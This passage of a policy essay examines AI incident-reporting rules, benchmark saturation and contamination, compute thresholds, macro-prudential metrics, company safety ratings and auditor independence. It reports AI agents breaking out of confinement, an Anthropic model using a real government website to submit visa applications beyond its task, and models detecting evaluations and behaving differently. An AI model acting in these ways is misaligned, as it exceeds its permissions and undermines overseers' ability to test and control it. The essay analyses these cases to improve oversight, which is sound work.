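No US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. In October 2026, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance for developers, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) Its ten practices include monitoring agents, preserving evidence, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

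The guidance defines an *SI control incident* as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those measures to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The actions need not have harmed anyone outside the company. If an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not a control incident. A *control near-miss* is an event that did not become an incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

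This definition depends on what the agent did, whereas California's depends mostly on whether people were hurt. It therefore covers events that can serve as early warnings. Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them. California would not require a report of this event, although it closely resembles a control incident.

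| Rules | Deadline | Did they cover the Hugging Face breach? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | No, according to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours | Not yet in force, and their definition is nearly the same as California's |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Disputed, though OpenAI notified the AI Office |
| Federal guidance | Voluntary | It came out later, but the breach fits its definition of a control incident |

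Incidents would be hard to count under the federal definition, because companies could reasonably disagree about which actions are "significant" and what their "implicit" policies were. The agencies ask each developer to set its own criteria for severity and leave a common severity score for future work. A company with strict internal rules would also record more incidents than one with loose rules, because its agents would have more rules to break.

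The White House made a stronger demand with less detail. President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for doing so. Until that process exists, companies have to guess which events count as incidents, and nobody can say whether they have complied. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists basic questions as future work, including how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility for an incident.

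### GovAI's recommendations and the aviation evidence

GovAI recommends seven changes to the state and EU rules. American aviation has tried something similar to most of them.

| GovAI's recommendation | Evidence from aviation |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Another crew had made the same mistake six weeks before the 1974 TWA crash, but pilots at other airlines never heard about it |
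| Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use | No close parallel |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | Dallas managers who investigated their own facility misclassified 62 events |
| Make it easier to establish whose agent was responsible | Little guidance, because controllers already know which aircraft they are handling |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Radar recordings showed that controllers had made errors which managers blamed on pilots |
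| Try out safe harbours, which protect those who report early and candidly | Protected controllers reported thousands of events missing from official records, but some avoided retraining they may have needed |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | The government had records of close encounters near Washington before the 2025 collision, and nobody acted on them effectively |

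The strongest case is for independent investigation and preserved data. Investigators at Dallas needed the surviving radar recordings to prove that managers had misclassified events. An AI company's logs could serve the same purpose, but if the company is allowed to delete them, it can make a bad decision impossible to check.

The aviation evidence is less favourable to *mandatory* reporting of near misses. Pilots report to NASA voluntarily and are protected when they do. Dallas managers misclassified errors that the facility had to record and that counted towards a national target. A near-miss law with penalties would be more like the Dallas arrangement than the NASA one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries, discusses combining mandatory reports above a threshold with voluntary channels.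 That combination fits the aviation record better. Reporting could be mandatory whenever an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission, since the victim can often confirm it, and voluntary for near misses that only the developer's staff can see.

Protected reporting may also achieve less for AI than it did for flying. A pilot who misunderstood an instruction usually finds out soon afterwards and can decide whether to report it. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have known about the false tip for about two months, so a promise of protection would not have led anyone to report it sooner. Developers first need something like the radar software that the Federal Aviation Administration installed near airports, which detected events without anyone having to report them.

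### Advice on implementation, and California's new proposals

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advises California on how to carry out SB 53. It describes the law as relying on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the means to check it. It recommends that the state make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents and decide early how its staff will triage reports. NASA's aviation reporting scheme is a useful model for triage, because experienced analysts screen every report quickly and study only some in detail.

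Checking companies' claims will be harder, because a date and a "short and plain statement" give the Office of Emergency Services very little to verify. To judge whether a company's account is honest, the office would need access to logs or an independent investigator who had seen them.

In November 2026 Newsom proposed wider changes, announced by his office in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include expanded incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and the power to cap AI self-improvement. Developers would need verified ways to contain and shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January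 Action* (2026).

The proposals for reporting and for shutdowns could work against each other. If a report might lead the state to switch off a company's most profitable model, the company has a strong reason to decide that an event does not need to be reported. California may well need the shutdown power, because a government that learns of a dangerous model must be able to act. But the more developers stand to lose by reporting, the less the state can rely on them to classify their own incidents. The state could reduce the conflict by stating in advance that an emergency order requires evidence of continuing danger, so that a company reporting a problem it had already fixed would have little to fear.

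### Liability and safe harbours

Companies worry that others will use their reports against them. Hoefer points out that a candid report may include what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Under the EU code, reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This helps a little, but others can still use the facts in the report, and the Commission can fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

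*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour that would shield companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

Such protection could shelter carelessness, and this risk is greater with companies than with pilots. A pilot gains nothing by straying off course and may die as a result, whereas a company may have saved money or released a product sooner by skipping a precaution.

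The size of the protection for reported incidents affects both whether a company reports incidents and whether it prevents them. Suppose the fine for an incident is $10 million, the authorities find out about one unreported incident in five, and the company cares only about money. Staying silent costs it $2 million on average, while reporting costs $10 million, so it stays silent. It will still spend $1 million on a precaution that would prevent the incident, because that is less than $2 million. With full immunity for reported incidents, the company reports everything but has no financial reason to pay for the precaution. If the fine for a reported incident is instead $1.5 million, the company will report, because that costs less than silence, and it will also pay for the precaution.

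Full immunity from fines would still leave real companies some reasons to be careful, since they have reputations to protect and may face claims from victims. But the example suggests that a safe harbour should reduce penalties rather than abolish them. American aviation also limits its protection in other ways, for instance by refusing the waiver to pilots with another recent violation. A company that runs millions of agents would nearly always have a recent violation, so that condition would have to change. A regulator could instead withhold protection when a company repeats a failure it had promised to fix.

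### Overload and secrecy

A wide definition could also produce more reports than regulators can handle. Under the federal guidance, developers should expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". If every blocked attempt counted as a near miss, one large test could generate thousands.

A high volume of reports can be manageable. NASA handles many aviation reports at low cost, but a pilot's report is a short account by someone who knows what happened, while an AI agent's actions may take days to reconstruct from logs. The Federal Aviation Administration had a similar problem when automatic detection produced more alerts than its small team could investigate. A sensible rule would let developers summarise minor near misses in groups and require full reports only for new kinds of failure and for events that got past several safeguards.

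How much of an incident report to keep secret is harder to settle. A report may describe a weakness that attackers could use before anyone fixes it, so some delay in publishing it and some redaction are justified. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the reporting system works. For example, the Commission has not said when OpenAI's report about the German wiki arrived or which article it fell under, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was late.

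Anonymity will also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. NASA can hide a pilot's identity by removing the name from a report, because thousands of pilots could have written it. Only a few companies train models large enough for SB 53 to cover, and readers may recognise an incident from the news. To keep the companies anonymous, California may have to make its annual report so vague that other developers cannot learn from it. The state could instead send developers a detailed account of each failure and how it was fixed soon after the event, and give the public a version without the technical details.

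Matias and Zhang raise a different objection, that these laws cover too few organisations. Developers release some models for anyone to download and run, and may never learn what those copies do. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Under SB 53, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold. Reports about such models would have to come from whoever runs the agent or suffers the damage. California's portal already accepts these reports, but the Office does not have to read them.

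## AI capability tests, thresholds and company ratings as indicators

Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. To judge a model earlier, governments can look at its scores on capability tests, the computing power used to train it, or ratings of the company that built it. Developers supply most of the information behind these indicators, and they can often improve the results without making the model safer.

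### Scores at the ceiling

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026, according to the technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Within 14 months, the problems had become too easy to separate the best models.

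American reactor indicators are saturated because nearly every plant is doing well, whereas a test of a dangerous skill becomes saturated when nearly every leading model has the skill, which is much worse. Suppose a regulator has 100 questions about making biological weapons and treats a score below 20 as reassuring. While models score 5, the regulator has a reason to allow their release. Once they score 95, the regulator knows it has lost that reason, but cannot tell whether the newest model is slightly or vastly more capable than the last one. It then needs a harder test when the risk is greatest.

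### Leaked questions and selective reporting

A model's score can also rise because developers train models on huge amounts of text, which may include published tests and their answers. According to the essay on the measurement trap in Issues in Science and Technology, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that several standard tests had got into the training data by accident. Meta's report on Llama 2 identified similar contamination.

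Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of questions of a certain kind. If 30 typical questions from a 100-question test leak and the model memorises the answers, it will get those 30 right plus 60 per cent of the other 70, for a score of 72. On new, equally hard questions, it would score 60. The 12-point gap is score inflation, which NAEP results revealed in Kentucky's schools. Test writers can keep their questions secret, but then outsiders cannot check the questions' quality, and the developer may still see them if the test runs on its computers.

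Developers can also choose which results to publish. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5 per cent chance of passing a safety test by luck. A developer that tries 20 settings has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one pass to report, if the results are independent. In tests of dangerous skills, the developer wants a low score and can get one by giving the model few tools and little time. Readers can learn little from a low score unless they know how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, a process called *elicitation*.

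*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. Public information rarely reveals whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. If developers had to register their test settings in advance and publish every run, they could no longer report only the run that happened to pass. They could still register a test that does little to draw out the model's capabilities, and then run it exactly as planned.

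### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases in one evaluation of its behaviour.

Car regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen had installed software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran until the test was over. The test measured emissions correctly, but the results did not reflect how the car ran in normal driving. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. An AI model can learn to behave differently during a test without anyone at the company intending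 it, and there may be no separate piece of code to find.

Researchers uncovered the discrepancy at Volkswagen by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in everyday use. In a March 2026 report cited in the Issues in Science and Technology essay, NIST, the US standards agency, found that such monitoring was underdeveloped. Far more money and attention went into testing models before release.

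### Tests with expiry dates

The essay makes three proposals for keeping tests informative. First, overseers should use several measures that constrain one another, and should not merge them into a single score. For software that screens job applicants, it suggests separately measuring accuracy, whether selection rates are equal across groups, and whether performance holds up with new kinds of applicants. A developer that improved accuracy at the expense of one group would then score visibly worse on another measure.

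Second, an organization should be permanently responsible for checking whether each test still tracks the risk it was written for. Warning signs include sudden saturation, shrinking differences between the top models, leaked questions, and test gains with no matching change in the real world. The last sign is the most useful, but it works only for common harms. If models score better on a test of resistance to fraud, a regulator can check whether fraud has fallen. It cannot do the same for a test of whether a model would help to start a pandemic, because pandemics are too rare to show a trend.

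Third, every major test should carry an expiry date, after which it is invalid unless someone revalidates it. This would stop regulators from relying on an old test out of habit. But a developer might lobby to let an inconvenient test lapse, and regulators would lose the ability to compare models over time. To avoid both problems, regulators could require developers to keep reporting scores after the expiry date, but stop counting good scores towards permission to release a model.

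The essay argues that all measures inevitably decay under enough pressure. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a partial counterexample. It has stayed informative for decades with few changes, but teachers don't see most of its questions and have little at stake in the results. AI developers compete openly on test scores, so the tests they use will probably decay much faster. A regulator could slow this by keeping some tests out of public rankings and marketing.

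### Computing-power cut-offs

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. These thresholds are attractive because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test. Training at this scale is also expensive, so small companies and most academics stay below the thresholds.

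A fixed threshold for training computation gives developers a reason to stay just under it. They can train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which gives it much of the larger model's ability with far less computation. They can also use less computation in training and more each time someone uses the model. California's law closes one loophole by counting later rounds of training as well as the first. In English ambulance data, inspectors could detect similar behaviour from a spike in recorded response times at eight minutes. That method would not work here, because too few companies train models of this size for a spike to stand out, and many do not publish how much computation they used.

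The compute thresholds also go out of date as training methods improve. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, the last of which is well below both thresholds. The model would be just as dangerous, but neither law would automatically cover it. The thresholds would probably still catch the newest and most capable models, because developers keep spending more on training, but they would miss a growing number of models as capable as the best from a few years earlier.

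The European Commission can update the EU threshold and can designate a model that falls below it. California's law is less flexible. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, a legislative analysis, explains that lawmakers narrowed the bill in response to opposition. They excluded models below the computing threshold, removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition, and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. They also raised the annual revenue at which a company counts as a "large" developer and takes on extra duties, from $100 million to $500 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across American states, where the strictest bills have failed and more modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law.

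A cut-off is easier to defend as a way to decide whom to examine than as a measure of danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at the governor's request, treats computing power as a first filter to combine with other evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed using it this way in a June essay quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). He called for compulsory outside testing of every model above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

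Even a threshold used as a filter can miss dangerous models, and nobody will find out if every model tested is above it. A regulator could test a small random sample of models below the threshold. If some of them had dangerous capabilities, that would be direct evidence that the threshold was too high.

### A proposal borrowed from banking

Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators mostly checked whether each bank was sound by itself. But many banks held similar risky assets, so they got into trouble together. Regulators later strengthened *macro-prudential* rules, which address risks that build up across the whole financial system. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes similar rules for the models that AI companies use internally, often before release. The scheme would start as a voluntary pilot and rely on three numbers.

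| Metric | How to calculate it | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) | Training computation × autonomy × reach | How much damage the model could do if it misbehaved |
| Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) | Hours that experts spend attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access | How thoroughly people have tested it |
| Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) | Consistency of safe behaviour on a standing set of hard tests, from 0 to 1 | How well its safety holds up under pressure |

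A model with a high ECAR, a low ARS or few testing hours would need larger "buffers". In banking, a buffer is spare capital that can absorb losses. For AI models, buffers are more testing and independent audits, and restrictions such as cutting the model off from networks, limiting its tools or slowing its deployment. The most important companies would face stricter rules, as the largest banks do.

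The buffers would also grow when the whole industry was advancing quickly. A "Capability Surge Index" would track that speed, and the regulator would have to respond to it publicly but could choose how. This is a sensible compromise between learning and control, because officials could not ignore a sharp rise, but no single figure would automatically trigger a penalty for a company.

Mehta expects companies to game all three metrics, as banks have gamed a similar calculation. A bank must hold capital in proportion to its *risk-weighted assets*, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Regulators let some banks estimate the weights with their own models, and banks chose favourable assumptions. Under the latest international rules, a bank's own estimate can no longer reduce the total below 72.5 per cent of what a standard formula gives.

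The same thing could easily happen with ECAR. Suppose a model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and a standard table rates its autonomy at 0.8 and its reach at 0.5, giving an ECAR of 8 × 10²⁵. If the developer argues for 0.6 and 0.3 instead, the figure falls by more than half, to 3.6 × 10²⁵, with no change to the model. A floor of 72.5 per cent of the standard figure would keep it from falling below 5.8 × 10²⁵. Mehta recommends using a standard table as a floor, publishing both figures, and requiring outside audits with penalties for serious misreporting. The table would be the hard part, because experts may disagree about whether a model's autonomy is 0.6 or 0.8, whereas a bank's standard formula can use facts such as the type of loan.

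Autonomy and reach also have a flaw even if no one games them. Mehta measures both relative to the highest level in the industry, which always scores 1. If the most autonomous model becomes twice as autonomous, its score stays at 1, while an unchanged rival drops from 0.8 to 0.4. The industry's total ECAR could therefore fall in a year when its models became more dangerous. The Capability Surge Index is based mainly on that total. It also includes test results, which may catch some of what ECAR misses, but fixed definitions of autonomy and reach would be better for detecting a build-up.

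A model confined to a test environment has almost no reach, so its ECAR is close to zero. Mehta would set a minimum reach for highly capable models. The Hugging Face breach is a good argument for setting it high, because OpenAI's models were supposed to be confined when they broke out.

Testing hours are easier to count, but they measure effort rather than results. The proposal's illustrative scale gives a weight of 1.0 to testing with full access to a model, which in-house staff usually have, and 0.2 to testing by sending it questions, which may be all that outsiders can do. If in-house staff get an independence weight of 0.3, 1,000 of their hours count as 300, while 500 hours by fully independent outsiders who can only send questions count as 100. A company could therefore raise its total most easily by having its own staff repeat old tests. Mehta would discount repeated work, but someone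 would have to judge what counts as a repeat. The robustness score has the weaknesses of any standing test, including that a model may behave well because it recognises the questions.

Mehta acknowledges limits to the comparison with banks. Accountants can check a bank's balance sheet, and investors constantly reassess the price of its shares and debt, but neither check exists for an AI model's capabilities. AI can also advance in weeks, whereas credit booms last years. A central bank can lend money to stop a banking panic, but no institution could do anything similar once a dangerous model had spread. The paper has no data, and the US agencies it names have no power to make companies report. Attaching penalties to these metrics would be premature, but a pilot could show whether different experts assessing the same model arrive at roughly the same figures.

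### A number for capping self-improvement

In November 2026 California's government proposed a power to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI. The Governor describes this as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input". The announcement gives no number for the cap. If the definition is read literally, a company could easily avoid it by having one employee approve the design.

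Several numbers could in principle serve as the limit, and each has a serious weakness.

| Possible measure | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research code written by AI | Companies can log it | Staff can make small edits and count the code as their own |
| Computing power used by AI-run research | Meters and logs can record it | Staff can approve experiments in bulk and call them human-run |
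| Score on tests of AI research skill | Regulators can compare models | It measures what a model can do, not what the company uses it for |
| How much AI speeds up research | It is closest to the actual worry | Nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI |

The speed-up is what California should care about, but it would make a poor legal limit. If a company makes a year's worth of progress in six months, AI may be the cause, or the company may have hired more people and bought more chips. The company would also produce the estimate itself.

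Computing power is probably the most enforceable of the four, because its use leaves records that an inspector can check. If the law capped AI-run research at 10 per cent of a company's computing power, a company that doubled its total could double its AI-run research. A fixed cap would avoid this but, like the other computing thresholds, would become outdated as methods improved. The law could also presume that any experiment started by an AI agent was AI-run unless the company had evidence that a person designed it. Otherwise, a company could stay under the cap by having a person sign off on each batch of experiments.

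Even a well-enforced limit on computing power could fail to slow progress if AI-run research became more productive per operation. The state would therefore also need estimates of the speed-up, to judge whether the cap still worked rather than to punish companies. The proposals also call for transparency about automated research. Starting with transparency would give officials a chance to see which figures companies can measure consistently before choosing one as a limit.

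### From 37 indicators to one grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates companies instead of models. The Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's Summer 2026 edition rates nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, with indicators ranging from safety test scores to the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy.

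The Institute's staff collected evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies until 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades on the American university scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero. Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C). The three companies that failed were xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

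Two invented companies illustrate how much information such an average loses.

| Area | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2 | 3 |
| Current harms | 2 | 0 |
| Safety frameworks | 2 | 3 |
| Existential safety | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 2 | 2 |
| Information sharing | 2 | 4 |
| **Average** | **2.0 (C)** | **2.0 (C)** |

Company A is mediocre at everything. Company B publishes excellent documents, but its products hurt people and it has no credible plan for controlling highly advanced AI ("existential safety"). A regulator should treat the two very differently. Company B could also improve its grade to a C+ by raising its governance score from 2 to 4 without fixing either failure, and it probably would if improving governance were cheaper.

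The real index has milder versions of this problem. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing but a D+ for existential safety. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if they approached certain dangers. Yet Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their overall grades from the previous edition, and Meta's went up. The Institute publishes the grades for each area, so careful readers can find all this, but most people will remember only the overall result, as with the World Bank's ranking.

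Small differences between grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score was only 0.02 below the boundary. If one of the seven experts had marked it a third of a grade higher throughout, its average would have risen by about 0.04, enough to keep its C+. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts disagreed. It added two indicators in this edition, on safety incidents and military use, so some changes in grades since the previous edition may be due to the change in method.

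Companies do not choose the index's graders, and they cannot tailor their conduct precisely to the weights, which each expert sets privately. These are real strengths, but much of the evidence still comes from the companies. The five that answered the survey took the top five places. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may itself raise a company's ranking, since it gives the experts more evidence and is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the Institute had organised. A careful company could reasonably disagree with that statement, so the index partly measures agreement with the organisation that publishes it.

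Ratings of countries measure safety even less directly. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, for example, combines digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. A high score suggests that a country can use AI, but it is not evidence that the country's developers are careful or that its officials could handle a serious incident. Because the index averages its components, strong infrastructure could offset weak regulation. Any rating that gives credit for having laws also risks repeating the mistake of Doing Business, which measured rules on paper more than what officials did.

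### Who tests, and who pays

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information should check developers' safety claims. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because testing one model reveals little about the company's security or how its managers make decisions. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI and so have an interest in the proposal, but this does not reduce the need for such audits.

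They define four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company chooses to provide. The second requires more access and less trust, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. An audit published today could therefore be thorough by current standards and still miss a deliberate lie. Findings would expire automatically when their assumptions no longer held, such as after a major model update.

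California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bans unregistered ones from auditing compliance with state law. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls its framework voluntary.

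The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) lets the developer pay the verifier market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result. Under AB 1405, reasonable payment likewise does not by itself compromise an auditor's independence. These rules are weaker than the system that worked in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat before the reform | Gujarat after the reform | California's two laws |
|---|---|---|---|
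| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Chance | The developer |
| Who pays | The factory | A common pool | The developer |
| Repeat measurements | No | A random 20% | No |
| Reward for accuracy | No | Yes, in the second year | No |

A developer banned from paying for a particular result can still hire a more lenient auditor next year. An auditor who wants to keep the client will understand this even if it isn't in the contract. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors reported false readings despite term limits and revocable licences.

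AB 1405 also bars auditors from checking their own work and requires them to state what they could not examine and to keep their evidence for ten years, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People can report an auditor's misconduct to the state. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it, but the final law bars them only during the audit. An auditor could therefore go easy on an AI company in the hope of being hired there once the audit ends.

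The laws also leave the state with little information about what auditors find. Under AB 1405, the audit report goes to the company. SB 813 requires verifiers to send the state a yearly report on their methods, funding and governance, but the report need not include audit results. Officials could not tell from these reports whether one verifier passed every client and another failed half of them. SB 813 also makes an audit relevant evidence in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, which gives developers a reason to want a favourable one.

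Brundage and colleagues recognise most of these risks. They recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and want an official body to audit them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes Anthropic's proposal for independent evaluation, under which evaluators would publish their reviews and be largely free to criticise the company.

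Repeat measurement may be easier for AI than it was for factories. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can save an exact copy of a model and the settings for each test. A second auditor could then rerun a random fifth of the tests, and large differences between the scores would be hard to attribute to changed conditions. The reruns would expose invented or selectively reported scores, but they would not settle disagreements over whether a safety plan is adequate. Both auditors could also get the same misleading score from a model that detected the test.

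Random assignment would be harder, because only a few organisations can audit the most advanced models. California could still assign auditors from an approved list for several years at a time and pay them from a levy on developers. The November proposals offer an opportunity to do this, because they would make independent audits compulsory. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, reports that Newsom has presented them as a blueprint for legislation. If lawmakers require audits but let developers keep choosing and paying the auditors, they will greatly expand the market for the kind of auditing that failed in Gujarat.
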